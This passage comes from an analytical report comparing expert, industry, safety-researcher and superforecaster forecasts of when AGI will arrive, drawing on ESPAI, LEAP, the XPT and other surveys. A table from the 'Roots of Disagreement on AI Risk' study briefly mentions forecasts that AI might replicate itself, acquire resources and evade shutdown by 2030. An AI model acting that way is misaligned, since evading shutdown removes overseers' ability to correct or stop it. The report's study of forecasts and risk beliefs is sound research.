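The last ratio is also an estimate. With an 11-year gap, a combined wait of 24 years and 39% of respondents from Asia, the wait would be about 17 years for the Asian group and 28 for the rest. The ratio's fall from between 1.7 and 1.9 to about 1.6 is too small to mean much, given how small the 2016 groups were. The disagreement may have narrowed slightly in relative terms or not changed.

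The four venues added in 2023 probably didn't distort the comparison much, since their authors' 50% date for HLMI differed from the other authors' by only about three months. But those are overall averages, which don't show how large the regional gap was among NeurIPS and ICML authors alone, the right group to compare with 2016.

By 2023 the regional gap was also smaller than the 17-year gap between the two answer formats. Comparing an Asian sample from one survey with an American sample from another could therefore easily hide the regional difference or double it if the surveys used different formats.

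### Possible explanations

Some of the survey results make certain explanations for the regional differences less likely, although the surveys were not designed to explain them.

Any differences in career stage, prominence or type of employer between the Asian and North American groups don't seem to be the main cause of the gap. It is still large in the 2016 regression, which controls for seniority and citations. In 2019, when Zhang and colleagues added citations, academic or industry employment, conference, familiarity with AI safety, question format and the expected value of HLMI for humanity to their model, the coefficient for Asia barely changed, from −0.47 to −0.50.

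The same result counts against the idea that Asian-educated researchers expect HLMI sooner because they are more hopeful about it. In 2023, they did seem somewhat more hopeful on one measure, giving a median probability of 15% that HLMI would turn out "extremely good", compared with 10% for the North American group. But their median was also higher on separate questions about human extinction from AI, at 10% against 5%. These researchers may expect AI to have bigger effects in both directions, and someone who thinks AI will be very powerful might well expect it sooner. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, and the 2019 model would not have detected it because it measured only the balance of good and bad outcomes.

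Another possibility is that people educated in Asia tend to give shorter timelines whatever the question. The two groups' forecasts differed by a factor of two for retail salespeople but were nearly identical for truck drivers (10.2 and 10.6 years), which doesn't fit this explanation well. But each group had only about 30 people, so this is weak evidence against it.

Several other explanations remain untested:

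- **Research area.** Asian and North American researchers may specialise in different parts of AI, some of which have progressed faster. ESPAI asks respondents which area they have worked in longest, so AI Impacts could compare regions within an area.
- **Language.** Many respondents probably answered in a second language, and "every task" or "feasibility, not adoption" may not come across in quite the same way. A survey could test this by randomly assigning bilingual respondents to a translation.
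- **Public debate.** People who grew up with different news coverage and different attitudes to automation may start from different assumptions. This is the explanation closest to "culture", and the hardest to test with a proxy that combines upbringing and schooling.

The regional gap could also be partly due to which researchers agreed to take part, but only if this skewed the Asian and North American results differently, and in the same direction in each survey.

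### Who is missing

The "Asia" category combines researchers educated in China, India, Japan and South Korea, and the 2016 paper singles out only China. If Indian and Chinese researchers disagreed by twenty years, the regional averages wouldn't show it. In 2023, the 72 people from outside Asia, Europe and North America were put in a single group, which was too small to give reliable separate dates for Africa or Latin America.

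All four surveys also recruited respondents through international publication venues, so they left out engineers who don't publish and researchers who publish mainly in national journals. LEAP does survey the general public, but only in the United States.

None of this measures what people working in a particular country think. The 2016 figures for China and the USA can't show whether staff at Chinese AI companies expect AGI sooner than staff at American ones, since some of the "Chinese" respondents may well have worked for the American companies. A useful survey would sample people by where they work now, record where they studied, and ask both groups the same HLMI question in both answer formats.

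## Do researchers in companies expect AGI sooner than researchers in universities?

Nobody has shown that researchers in companies expect AGI sooner than researchers in universities. The clearest published test among conference authors found no significant difference between the two groups, and LEAP found few differences between its experts who work in industry and its other experts. The heads of AI companies name much earlier years than these groups, but they are a few people who chose to speak, so their estimates may not be typical of the industry.

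"Industry" covers three different groups. Industry-affiliated authors publish at AI conferences and work for any kind of company, such as a leading AI lab, a bank or a car maker. Technical staff at frontier AI companies build the most capable models, whether or not they publish. The leaders of those companies speak for them in public. Surveys have reached many industry-affiliated authors and a few technical staff, while the leaders' AGI estimates come from interviews, essays and posts.

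### Authors at AI conferences

Zhang and colleagues included workplace in two of their regressions on how long respondents to the 2019 survey expected to wait for human-level AI. In the fuller model, academics expected to wait 19% longer than the others (a coefficient of 0.176 on the logarithm of the wait, with a standard error of 0.177). That would be seven or eight years, given the sample's overall expected wait of about 40 years, but the 95% interval runs from 16% shorter to 69% longer. In a simpler model, without region, gender or question format, the difference was 9%. Both differences could easily be due to chance.

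This result is consistent with no gap between the sectors, but also with a gap about as large as the one between regions in the same survey, where the North American group's expected wait was 1.6 times the Asian group's. The interval is wide partly because so few respondents worked only in industry. About 80% of the survey's respondents worked in academia and 35% in industry, so at least 15% worked in both. If the 289 people in the regression had the same mix, only about 58 of them had no academic post.

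The ESPAI papers give even less information on dates by sector. In 2016, 82% of respondents worked in academia and 21% in industry, but the regression in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* has no term for workplace. If the same shares held among the 259 people who forecast HLMI, only about 54 of them worked in industry, so a comparison would have been weak anyway.

A sector gap could also arise indirectly, if companies employed more senior or more widely cited researchers and those researchers gave different dates. In the 2016 regression, respondents one standard deviation above average in citations (on a log scale) expected a wait about 10% shorter, and those one standard deviation above average in seniority expected a wait about 10% longer. Neither effect was close to significant (p = 0.45 and p = 0.47). The intervals include effects of 30% or 40%, but Grace and colleagues also found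 no significant effect of citations or time in the field in 2023, with a much larger sample.

For 2023 the same paper splits HLMI dates by region, citations and time in the field, but not by sector. It compares academia and industry only on how HLMI would turn out:

| Median probability that HLMI's long-run impact is... | Industry | Academia |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 12.75% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 25% |
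| Neutral | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 15% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% |

The median estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI were also the same, at 5%. Industry authors seem slightly more hopeful, but this is poor evidence about when they expect AGI. In the 2019 regression, how good or bad people expected human-level AI to be had almost no relationship with when they expected it. Grace and colleagues say that most demographic factors had "minimal influence" on beliefs about HLMI's arrival and outcome. They collected data on employer type but give no figure for it.

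The 2023 survey could probably answer the question for conference authors. If its 1,714 HLMI forecasts vary about as much as the 2019 ones did, and the mix of employers is similar, the standard error would fall from 0.177 to about 0.07, which is small enough to detect a gap of about 15%. AI Impacts has posted the anonymised answers online, so someone may only need to run the regression. However, people in industry were 61% as likely to respond as the average person contacted, so the industry authors who did answer may not be typical.

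### LEAP's four groups of experts

LEAP has no group made up only of university researchers, so the closest comparison is between its 76 computer scientists and its 76 industry staff. Of the computer scientists, 41 are professors, including 30 at top-20 institutions, but the rest include researchers at institutes outside universities.

Murphy and colleagues call the differences between the four groups "small and rarely statistically significant". For the first three waves, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* compares every pair of groups on each forecast where a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, six for each of 68 forecasts, 32 (7.8%) showed a significant difference at the 5% level.

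Chance alone should produce about 20 significant results, so the institute is a little generous in calling 32 similar to what chance would produce. If the comparisons were independent, chance would produce 32 or more only about 1% of the time. But they are far from independent, since the same people answer many of the questions and each group appears in half of the pairs. A few unusual panelists could produce a cluster of significant results. The extra 12 may reflect modest differences between the groups, or only chance.

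The tests would also miss small differences. With two groups of 76, the averages have to be roughly a third of a standard deviation apart to differ significantly. A count of significant results also ignores direction, so it wouldn't reveal an industry group that expected slightly faster progress on nearly every question. But the panel is large enough to show some differences. Its 60 superforecasters differed significantly from the experts on about 30% of forecasts, although pooling all the experts into one group made those differences easier to detect.

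The experts disagree a lot with each other. Murphy and colleagues attribute 51% of the total variation in forecasts to disagreement between experts, and the rest to each expert's own uncertainty. For example, a quarter of experts expect AI-discovered drugs to bring in most of the revenue from newly approved US drugs in 2040, while another quarter expect less than 10%. Knowing whether an expert works for a company or a university doesn't help much in predicting their forecasts. This goes against the common belief that people at AI companies are optimistic and economists are sceptical.

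All of these comparisons come from 2025, before LEAP asked its panel about AGI. The questions covered topics such as benchmark scores, electricity use and the share of working hours assisted by AI. People could agree on those for 2030 and still disagree about when AI will match professionals in every desk job. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported AGI dates from Wave 8 in an article that gave a single median for all experts, 2050. That median is compatible with industry staff expecting AGI in 2040 and policy researchers in 2060, or with no difference between the groups.

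### Staff at the leading AI companies

Only 20 of LEAP's 76 industry respondents (26%) work for one of the five companies that the institute counts as leading, so the group's median is weak evidence of what staff at those companies expect.

Suppose all 20 gave earlier dates than everyone else in the industry group. The median of the 76 would then fall about a third of the way through the other 56 answers, ordered from earliest to latest, instead of halfway. If those 56 people mostly agreed with each other, the group's median would hardly move, even if the 20 expected AGI next year. So frontier-lab staff could expect AGI much sooner than everyone else even if industry as a whole differs little from the other groups.

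Publishing the 20 people's answers separately would help only a little. Even with a random sample of 20, the 95% interval for the median runs from the sixth-earliest answer to the fifteenth, roughly the middle half of the answers. If staff at these companies disagree as much as other experts do, that interval could easily span decades. The 20 also agreed to join a demanding monthly panel, so they aren't a random sample of their colleagues.

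*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) is a more promising source because it surveys employees at AI companies as a separate group, alongside academic economists, AI policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. However, it covers AI's effect on the US economy, not the date of AGI, and "AI companies" is a broader category than frontier labs.

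No published survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have asked a representative sample of frontier-lab employees when they expect AGI. Such a survey would need a list of staff to sample from, enough anonymity for them to disagree with their employer, and a question that another group had already answered, such as ESPAI's question about HLMI. Until then, claims about what "people inside the labs" believe rest on public posts and on what acquaintances and the most outspoken employees say.

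### Doubts about scaling are not late dates

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) surveyed 475 people about AI research, and 76% of them thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. That question didn't ask when AGI would arrive, so the result doesn't show that researchers expect it much later than company leaders, who have given early dates.

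However, AAAI asked whether scaling would produce AGI, not when AGI would arrive, so two people with different timelines could both answer "unlikely". Suppose both give scaling alone a 20% chance of producing AGI by 2040 and don't expect that chance to rise much afterwards. If scaling doesn't succeed by 2040, one gives new methods a 50% chance of having done so by then, and the other gives them 10%. The first person's total chance of AGI by 2040 is 60% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5), so the year by which they consider AGI 50% likely is before 2040. The second person's total is only 28%.

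Conversely, someone in the 24% could be confident that scaling will be enough and still expect AGI late, because they think the chips and power stations will take thirty years to build.

The phrase "current approaches" is also ambiguous, because AI companies keep changing their methods. Respondents may disagree about whether a model trained to reason at length is more scaling or a new idea. Someone who considers it a new idea, and expects several more of similar importance by 2030, could doubt that scaling will lead to AGI and still expect AGI soon.

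ESPAI offers some evidence that researchers don't attribute progress to scaling alone. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked how much slower AI would have advanced over the past decade if any one of five inputs had been halved: researchers' effort, the fall in computing costs, training data, funding or progress in algorithms. Respondents thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress most, but that every input had mattered substantially. People who think this way could easily doubt that scaling is enough and still expect AGI fairly soon.

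A survey can avoid the ambiguity by asking the same people about both. LEAP's Wave 8 came close to this, with one question about when AGI will arrive and another about what would enable or block it by 2040.

### What company leaders have said

*Introducing LEAP* sets the panel's forecasts beside public statements by the heads of four AI companies:

| Leader | Date of statement | What they expected | When |
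|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, xAI | December 2024 | AI more intelligent than any single human | By the end of 2025 ("increasingly likely") |
| Elon Musk, xAI | December 2024 | AI more intelligent than all humans combined | By 2030 (about 100%) |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | January 2025 | AI "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" | By 2026 or 2027 |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2025 | AGI | "Probably" during President Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029 |
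| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | August 2025 | Something one could "sort of reasonably call AGI" | "Maybe" in 5 to 10 years, so 2030 to 2035 |

Murphy and colleagues summarise the leaders' dates as 2026 to 2029, but that leaves out Hassabis. His range starts in about 2030, and he suggested AGI would arrive at "possibly the lower end" of it. The leaders' dates differ by up to nine years, depending on which statements one compares.

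They were also talking about different things. Altman doesn't define AGI in his statement, and Amodei's "almost all" is easier to meet than HLMI's "every task". Their confidence varies too, from Musk's near-certainty to Hassabis's "maybe". Some statements are hardly forecasts. In May 2025 Amodei said that AI *could* raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The institute contrasts this with the median expert's forecast that white-collar employment in the US will grow by 2% by 2030, compared with 6.8% if past trends continued, although Amodei was warning about what might happen rather than giving a middle estimate.

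The table contains a few statements that company leaders volunteered. Nobody surveyed leaders systematically, so those who expect AGI later, or who prefer not to give a year, don't appear in it. The institute also chose the quotations to illustrate what it calls "aggressive predictions". They can show that some prominent leaders expect AGI soon, but not what the typical leader expects.

Even so, these leaders expect AGI much sooner than the typical survey respondent, and wording probably can't explain the whole gap. Leaders name years, so the fairest ESPAI comparison is with the respondents who gave years instead of probabilities. In 2023 that group put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, in 2040. Altman spoke of four years, though his definition may be easier to meet. LEAP's figures are more recent and mostly for an easier target, but they are no closer to the leaders' dates. The median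 expert's answers in Wave 8 imply only about a 20% chance (25% of 80%) of an agreed AGI by 2039, which is later than every date in the table.

However, this compares a few individuals with the middle of a large group, and any large group with such varied opinions will include some people with early dates. Some groups do give early dates as a whole. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, half of the forecasters expected HLMI by 2030, and 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI. The definition of HLMI was essentially the one ESPAI used for its 2047 estimate. Most of those with AI experience had five years or less, but that probably doesn't explain their early dates, since seniority didn't predict dates in ESPAI.

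Some people who don't work in AI also expect AGI early. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that, as of February 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033. Their definition has four conditions and differs from all of those above, but 2033 falls inside Hassabis's range. So some company leaders expect AGI sooner than the typical respondent in broad expert surveys, but not sooner than everyone else.

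It is also unclear whether the leaders' timelines differ from those of their own staff. If frontier-lab employees mostly share their leaders' timelines, then those companies do differ from universities, but existing surveys don't group respondents finely enough to show it. If the employees' timelines are closer to those of other researchers, the difference is between the leaders and their staff. LEAP's panel includes only 20 frontier-lab employees, too few to show which is the case.

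## Do people who work on AI safety expect AGI sooner than other AI researchers?

People who work on AI safety probably expect AGI sooner than AI researchers in general, but nobody has surveyed representative samples of both groups with the same question at the same time. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit for leaders in the field estimated the year by which AGI would have a 50% chance of arriving. Their median answer was 2033, well before the dates from ESPAI or LEAP.

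### Who counts as a safety researcher

Research teams have used different definitions of who works on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, because they have no list of people in the field to start from. A survey of conference authors, by comparison, can start from a list of papers.

LEAP classifies people by employer and has no group for safety researchers, so one who works at Anthropic counts as industry and one at a think tank counts as policy. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) relied more on self-description in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*. They surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and asked how involved they were in that work. Other teams have surveyed the people at an event or asked people already in the field to recommend participants.

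A looser definition of people who work on AI safety would include anyone familiar with the subject. Zhang and colleagues included familiarity in their fullest model of the timeline estimates that conference authors gave in 2019, and found no significant effect. But a researcher can know the arguments about AI risk well and reject them, so familiarity is a poor proxy for working on safety.

### Conferences on general intelligence

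The early evidence comes from people interested in general intelligence, who may or may not care about safety. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed four groups in 2012 and 2013. It asked by what years there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that a machine existed that could do most human professions as well as a typical person. The paper calls this HLMI, but its definition is much easier to meet than ESPAI's definition of HLMI.

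| Group | Responses | Median 50% year | Median 90% year | Mean 50% year | Mean chance of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 2080 | 2092 | 18% |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 2065 | 2073 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 2093 | 2097 | 6% |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 2070 | 2072 | 8% |

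All four groups answered the same question in the same format, so wording doesn't explain why the AGI group's median was eight to ten years earlier than the other groups'. But the difference isn't robust. The most-cited authors' mean was a year earlier than the AGI group's. Means are sensitive to a few very late answers, and respondents could choose any year up to 5000. Medians can also be unstable, because people tend to choose round years and a few changed answers can move the median from 2040 to 2050. At the 10% mark, the Greek association's median was 2020, earlier than the AGI group's 2022.

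The AGI group also supplied 72 of the 170 responses, and its median of 2040 is the same as the survey's overall median. If the four groups had been weighted equally, the overall median would probably have been later.

Most of the AGI group were not safety researchers. They were recruited from two linked conferences in Oxford, one on general AI and the other on its impacts and risks. Only 7 of the 111 participants came just for the conference on impacts and risks. Müller and Bostrom describe the AGI participants as committed to the view that AI research should return to the goal of general intelligence, and say the vast majority do technical work.

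Groups that were more worried about AI did not always expect AGI much sooner. The philosophy and theory group put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 18%, more than twice the most-cited authors' figure, but its median date was only two years earlier.

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, found a larger gap. In summer 2018, they approached random attendees at two mainstream conferences, ICML and IJCAI, and at a joint conference on human-level AI that included the annual AGI conference. They received 119 complete responses from ICML and IJCAI and 45 from the joint conference. They asked how many years it would take for AI to be able to do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks that people are currently paid to do, at least as well as a typical human.

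The comparison comes from a regression on the logarithm of the expected wait, with controls for occupation, gender and region of residence. For a single system able to do 99% of tasks, the coefficient for attending the human-level AI conference was −0.774, which means attendees expected to wait about 46% as long as the others (e^−0.774). The median wait in the whole sample was 50 years, which suggests a gap of very roughly 30 years between the two groups. For AI that can do half of all tasks, attendees expected to wait 69% as long, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.06). The groups may disagree more about distant milestones than about nearer ones, although with only 45 people in the smaller group, this pattern could be noise.

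Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that people at the human-level AI conference were less uncertain, as measured by the number of years between a person's 10% and 90% dates. For the 99% system, that span was about 47% as long as everyone else's, and the expected wait was shorter by almost exactly the same proportion. So relative to how far ahead they were looking, these attendees seem to have been no more confident than everyone else.

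Both surveys suggest that people who share an interest in AGI expect it sooner. Safety researchers who focus on AGI have that interest too, but people can have it without doing any safety work.

### Surveys of people in AI safety

Recent surveys that asked people in AI safety for dates are few, small and self-selected.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on interviews with 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked them for a range of dates for the first AI able to do roughly all economically valuable cognitive tasks more cheaply than a human. The selection was partly random, but favoured seniority, variety of opinion and background, and people who were easy to track down. All of them took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Nobody was available from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long influenced the field.

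Some interviewees gave a median and others an interval, and many preferred their own definition of human-level AI, so combining their answers wouldn't give a meaningful group estimate. Seven interviewees expected the first human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, with some changes, while four expected something quite different. Daniel Filan, one of the sceptics about language models, thought human-level AI was possible within ten years and said it would be "pretty weird" if it took more than a hundred.

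The February 2026 survey covered people at the Summit on Existential Security, a small event that the Centre for Effective Altruism runs for leaders in work on existential risk. The organisers asked respondents for the year by which AGI would have a 50% chance of existing. They defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than human workers, and told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption.

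The median was 2033, and the middle half of the answers ran from 2031 to 2036. The latest answer was 2045, so every respondent gave an earlier date than ESPAI's 2047. Forty-eight people also gave a 25% year, and the median of those was 2030.

The size of this gap depends on which ESPAI figure one uses. The summit's wording is closest to ESPAI's question about occupations, for which the 2023 date was 2116. But the summit's wording allowed a tenth of all roles to remain with humans, which probably matters a lot. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey, the median wait for 99% of tasks was one and a half to two times as long as the wait for 90%. If the same applied to the summit, its seven-year wait would become 11 to 14 years, giving a date between 2037 and 2040. In the 2023 ESPAI, respondents who gave years instead of probabilities, as the summit's did, put HLMI at 2040. So the gap could be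 more than eighty years or almost nothing, and AI authors may well have moved their dates since 2023.

LEAP is a better comparison because Wave 8 began only about two months after the summit's survey. The median LEAP expert's answers imply about a 20% chance of an agreed AGI by 2039, while 73% of the summit's respondents thought AGI was at least 50% likely by 2035. LEAP's definition excludes physical work, which should make its date earlier, since several summit respondents said they gave later dates because of physical jobs (one to three years later, in one case). LEAP's definition is stricter about desk jobs, but a difference this large probably reflects real disagreement about AI.

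That may still not show how much the safety field as a whole disagrees with everyone else. The summit was by invitation, and the results include only people who agreed to share their answers publicly. One critic thought the organisers had mostly invited people from one cluster of opinion, which he guessed represents about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Others named camps they considered separate, including campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine-learning researchers. A median of 2033 describes this gathering well, but a survey of safety researchers at universities could easily give a later date.

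### Danger and dates are separate questions

Respondents to the summit survey also estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher probabilities, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), so differences in AGI dates accounted for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. The correlation may be weak partly because everyone at the summit was already fairly worried and expected AGI fairly soon, so their answers varied less.

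*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, compared two groups of 11 people who differed much more about the danger, in an eight-week project in April and May 2023. The "concerned" group were safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI, found mostly through staff at the funder Open Philanthropy and the wider effective altruism community. The "sceptical" group were nine superforecasters and two subject experts who had put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. Participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31.

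| Median forecast | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% |
| Powerful AI exists by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Powerful AI exists by 2100 but is not widely deployed | 4% | 20.4% |
| World economy grows by more than 15% in some year by 2070 | 43% | 2% |
| Evaluators find by 2030 that AI can replicate itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% |
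| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2045 | 2450 |

"Powerful AI" here means AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains, as judged by a panel of US economists. The two groups gave almost the same probability that it would arrive by 2100, but the concerned group's estimate of the danger was more than 150 times the other group's.

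They may still have disagreed about when powerful AI would arrive. Someone who gives it a 50% chance of arriving by 2035 and someone who gives it a 50% chance by 2070 could both think it 90% likely by 2100. The study has no median date for powerful AI, so the gap could be anywhere from zero to several decades.

Other answers suggest that the concerned participants did expect faster progress. On economic growth, the highest answer from a sceptic (11.2%) was below the lowest from a concerned participant (15%). Sceptics argued that new breakthroughs were needed, that robotics would lag and that companies would be slow to adopt AI. Concerned participants replied that existing methods might be enough, and that AI would speed up AI research once it reached human level. But some of the sceptics' arguments were about what happens after powerful AI exists. They thought a "long tail" of important tasks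 might still need people. This would help to explain why they expected powerful AI this century but human displacement only in 2450, if at all (three of the 11 answered "never").

The comparison is also mostly between safety researchers and superforecasters. The sceptical group had only two subject experts, so the comparison can't show how concerned AI researchers differ from unconcerned ones. Because Rosenberg and colleagues chose the groups for their disagreement about risk, neither is a typical sample of its community.

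### The AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project, the small research group behind *AI 2027*, has some of the earliest AGI forecasts in the field. On November 10, 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher, good enough that a company could do without human researchers, would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI development by a substantial amount.

This event is narrower than HLMI because it concerns one kind of work in one kind of company. The AI also doesn't have to be cheaper than people, as HLMI does, because a company might prefer automated researchers that work faster even if they cost more. The team expects automated research to speed up later progress, but the time it then takes to reach HLMI has to be forecast separately.

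ESPAI has a question about something closer to a Superhuman AI Researcher. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2023 the median respondent gave AI a 5% chance of being able to do an AI researcher's job by 2033, and 10% by 2043. Those answers are three years older than the AI Futures forecast, and questions about occupations tend to produce late dates. Still, timing and wording would need to have an enormous effect to explain the gap between 5% by 2033 and "likely in 2027".

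The team also gives a 35% to 65% chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which could automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. This definition is much closer to LEAP's definition of AGI, though in one respect harder to meet, because the AI must outperform top experts. The median LEAP expert gives AGI about a 20% chance by 2039, so the forecasts differ greatly even though the definitions are fairly similar.

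Lifland and colleagues say their biggest single source of evidence was an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR put Anthropic's AI progress at about twice its historical rate, though it considered anything from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration. Extrapolations by Lifland's team give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The team's members work together and used the same evidence, so their agreement supports 2027 much less than the same answer from several independent groups would. Even the summit's respondents, surveyed nine months earlier, mostly didn't expect AGI until the 2030s, although their definition included physical work.

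### Do early dates lead to safety work, or the reverse?

If safety researchers do expect AGI sooner, that expectation may have drawn them to the field. Commenting on the summit's results, titotal pointed out that someone who expects AGI in 2090 has less reason to change career over it now, and that people who worry mainly about the harms of present-day AI often call themselves AI ethicists instead. Alternatively, safety researchers' estimates may move earlier after they join, because they spend their days thinking about advanced AI among colleagues who expect it soon.

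The older conference surveys fit the first explanation a little better. People interested in general AI gave early dates for AGI without necessarily working on safety, so safety work can't be the only cause of early estimates. If the safety field recruits from people with that interest, its members would expect AGI early from the start. But people who attended those conferences may have influenced each other in the same way.

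There is some evidence that colleagues' opinions influence estimates of AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues asked participants how they would react if, by 2030, at least three of five named alignment researchers had halved their estimates of existential risk. For the concerned group, this was one of the most informative questions in the study. One participant's estimate would fall from 30% to 15%. Of the nine sceptics who answered, seven would not change theirs. The researchers think the concerned participants would mostly treat their colleagues' change of mind as a sign of important new information, rather than simply defer to them. However, the question was about risk, and people may be less willing to follow their colleagues on dates.

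Exposure to the other side had little effect. Over eight weeks, the sceptics' median risk estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to policymakers and the public taking AI risk more seriously, not to anything the sceptics had said. This is weak evidence that arguments alone don't change people's minds quickly. We can infer little from it about the effect of spending years in the field. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, the journal version (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025), also concentrates on beliefs about risk.

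A third explanation is that the same trait leads people both to expect AGI early and to work on safety. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* notes that the concerned group put more weight on multi-step theoretical arguments. Some early reviewers of the study suspected that people in this group were also more open to new experiences. Such people might find it easier to accept that AGI could arrive soon and could be catastrophic, whatever their colleagues think. The institute lists this as a question for future research.

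Existing surveys can't separate these explanations because respondents give dates only after they have joined the field. Some organisers have started to survey people earlier. In a comment on *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*, the team behind Alignment Jam, a series of safety events, mentions surveys of participants' attitudes before and after two of its events, and a survey of 70 people about which arguments had convinced them that AI is risky. But a single event is probably too short to show how a career affects people's views, and people may misremember what changed their minds.

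Training programmes for new safety researchers could collect better evidence by asking every applicant for the year by which they think high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is 50% likely, then asking again one and three years later, including the applicants they rejected. If applicants already gave much earlier dates than other AI researchers, that would support the idea that early dates draw people into the field. The rejected applicants are needed for comparison because everyone's dates may move when AI advances. If the dates of those who narrowly got in moved much earlier than the dates of those who narrowly missed out, the likely cause would be the work or the people they met there.

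## Do superforecasters and the public expect AGI later than AI experts?

Superforecasters gave later dates than experts in 2022, but by spring 2026 the two groups gave almost the same dates. It is hard to say how much of that change is real, because the two studies surveyed different people about different events. On most questions, the US public expects slower progress than the experts do.

### The 2022 tournament

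The Forecasting Research Institute ran the XPT from June to October 2022 with 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023), a summary written with the institute, instead gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Only some of the experts worked on AI, while others specialised in nuclear weapons, biological threats or existential risk in general.

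*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the tournament worked. Participants first forecast alone, then joined online teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. The organisers next merged each superforecaster team with an expert team for a second round of debate, after which everyone forecast again. Forecasts about 2100 couldn't be checked in 2022, so on long-run questions the institute rewarded people for predicting what other participants would forecast and for writing persuasive explanations.

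For the AGI question, participants estimated the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-ran the 2012–13 survey of AI conferences, would affirm by 2030, 2050 or 2100 that AGI exists. Like LEAP's question about a vote of its own panel, this question has a definite outcome, but the answer depends partly on Bostrom's standards.

A separate question asked when a single system would meet four criteria for "advanced AI". It had to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to unmask it, answer questions well across many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. 80,000 Hours treats these criteria as Metaculus's definition of AGI, but Hadshar notes that they are only some of the criteria in the stricter of two Metaculus questions.

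| Median forecast, October 2022 | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2050 | AGI by 2100 | Year of "advanced AI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 2060 |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 2046 |
| AI experts only | 9% | 46% | 87% | 2046 |

Superforecasters expected to wait 38 years for advanced AI, about 1.6 times as long as the 24 years experts expected. The AGI question has no forecast for the year when the probability reaches 50%, but linear interpolation between its dates gives about 2077 for superforecasters and 2056 for experts. Both groups were very unsure. For advanced AI, the median superforecaster's 90% range ran from 2035 to 2120, and the median expert's from 2029 to 2097.

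Only about 30 superforecasters and 12 to 15 experts gave AGI probabilities, and just five of those experts worked on AI. Even the full range of answers from a random sample of five would have only about a 94% chance of containing the median of the group it was drawn from. The difference between 3% and 9% for 2030 is therefore very weak evidence that AI specialists differed from the other experts. The question about advanced AI had slightly more respondents, with nine AI experts and 32 to 34 superforecasters.

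After the tournament, the institute surveyed a larger group. It asked for the probability by 2070 of AGI in a different sense, meaning cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labor, or AI that changes the world about as much as that would. The median was 13% among 78 superforecasters, 25% among 59 experts, and 20% among the 23 of those experts who specialised in AI. Superforecasters again gave the lowest probability, this time in a sample large enough to take seriously.

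But both groups' probabilities had fallen sharply. A straight line through the earlier answers gives AGI by 2070 a probability of about 42% among superforecasters and 61% among experts. Some of the fall may be due to the extra respondents, or to the lack of prizes and teamwork in this survey. However, the survey ran from November 2022 to February 2023, so many people will have answered after OpenAI released ChatGPT, which should have raised their estimates. The change of question seems to have lowered both groups' probabilities by around 30 percentage points, more than twice the 12-point gap between them.

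People also answered inconsistently within the survey. About 38% of superforecasters agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, although only 26% had given it a probability of 50% or more by 2070. Among the experts, the figures were 61% and 36%. The XPT is therefore decent evidence that its superforecasters expected AGI later than its experts did, but poor evidence of how much later.

### What the debate changed

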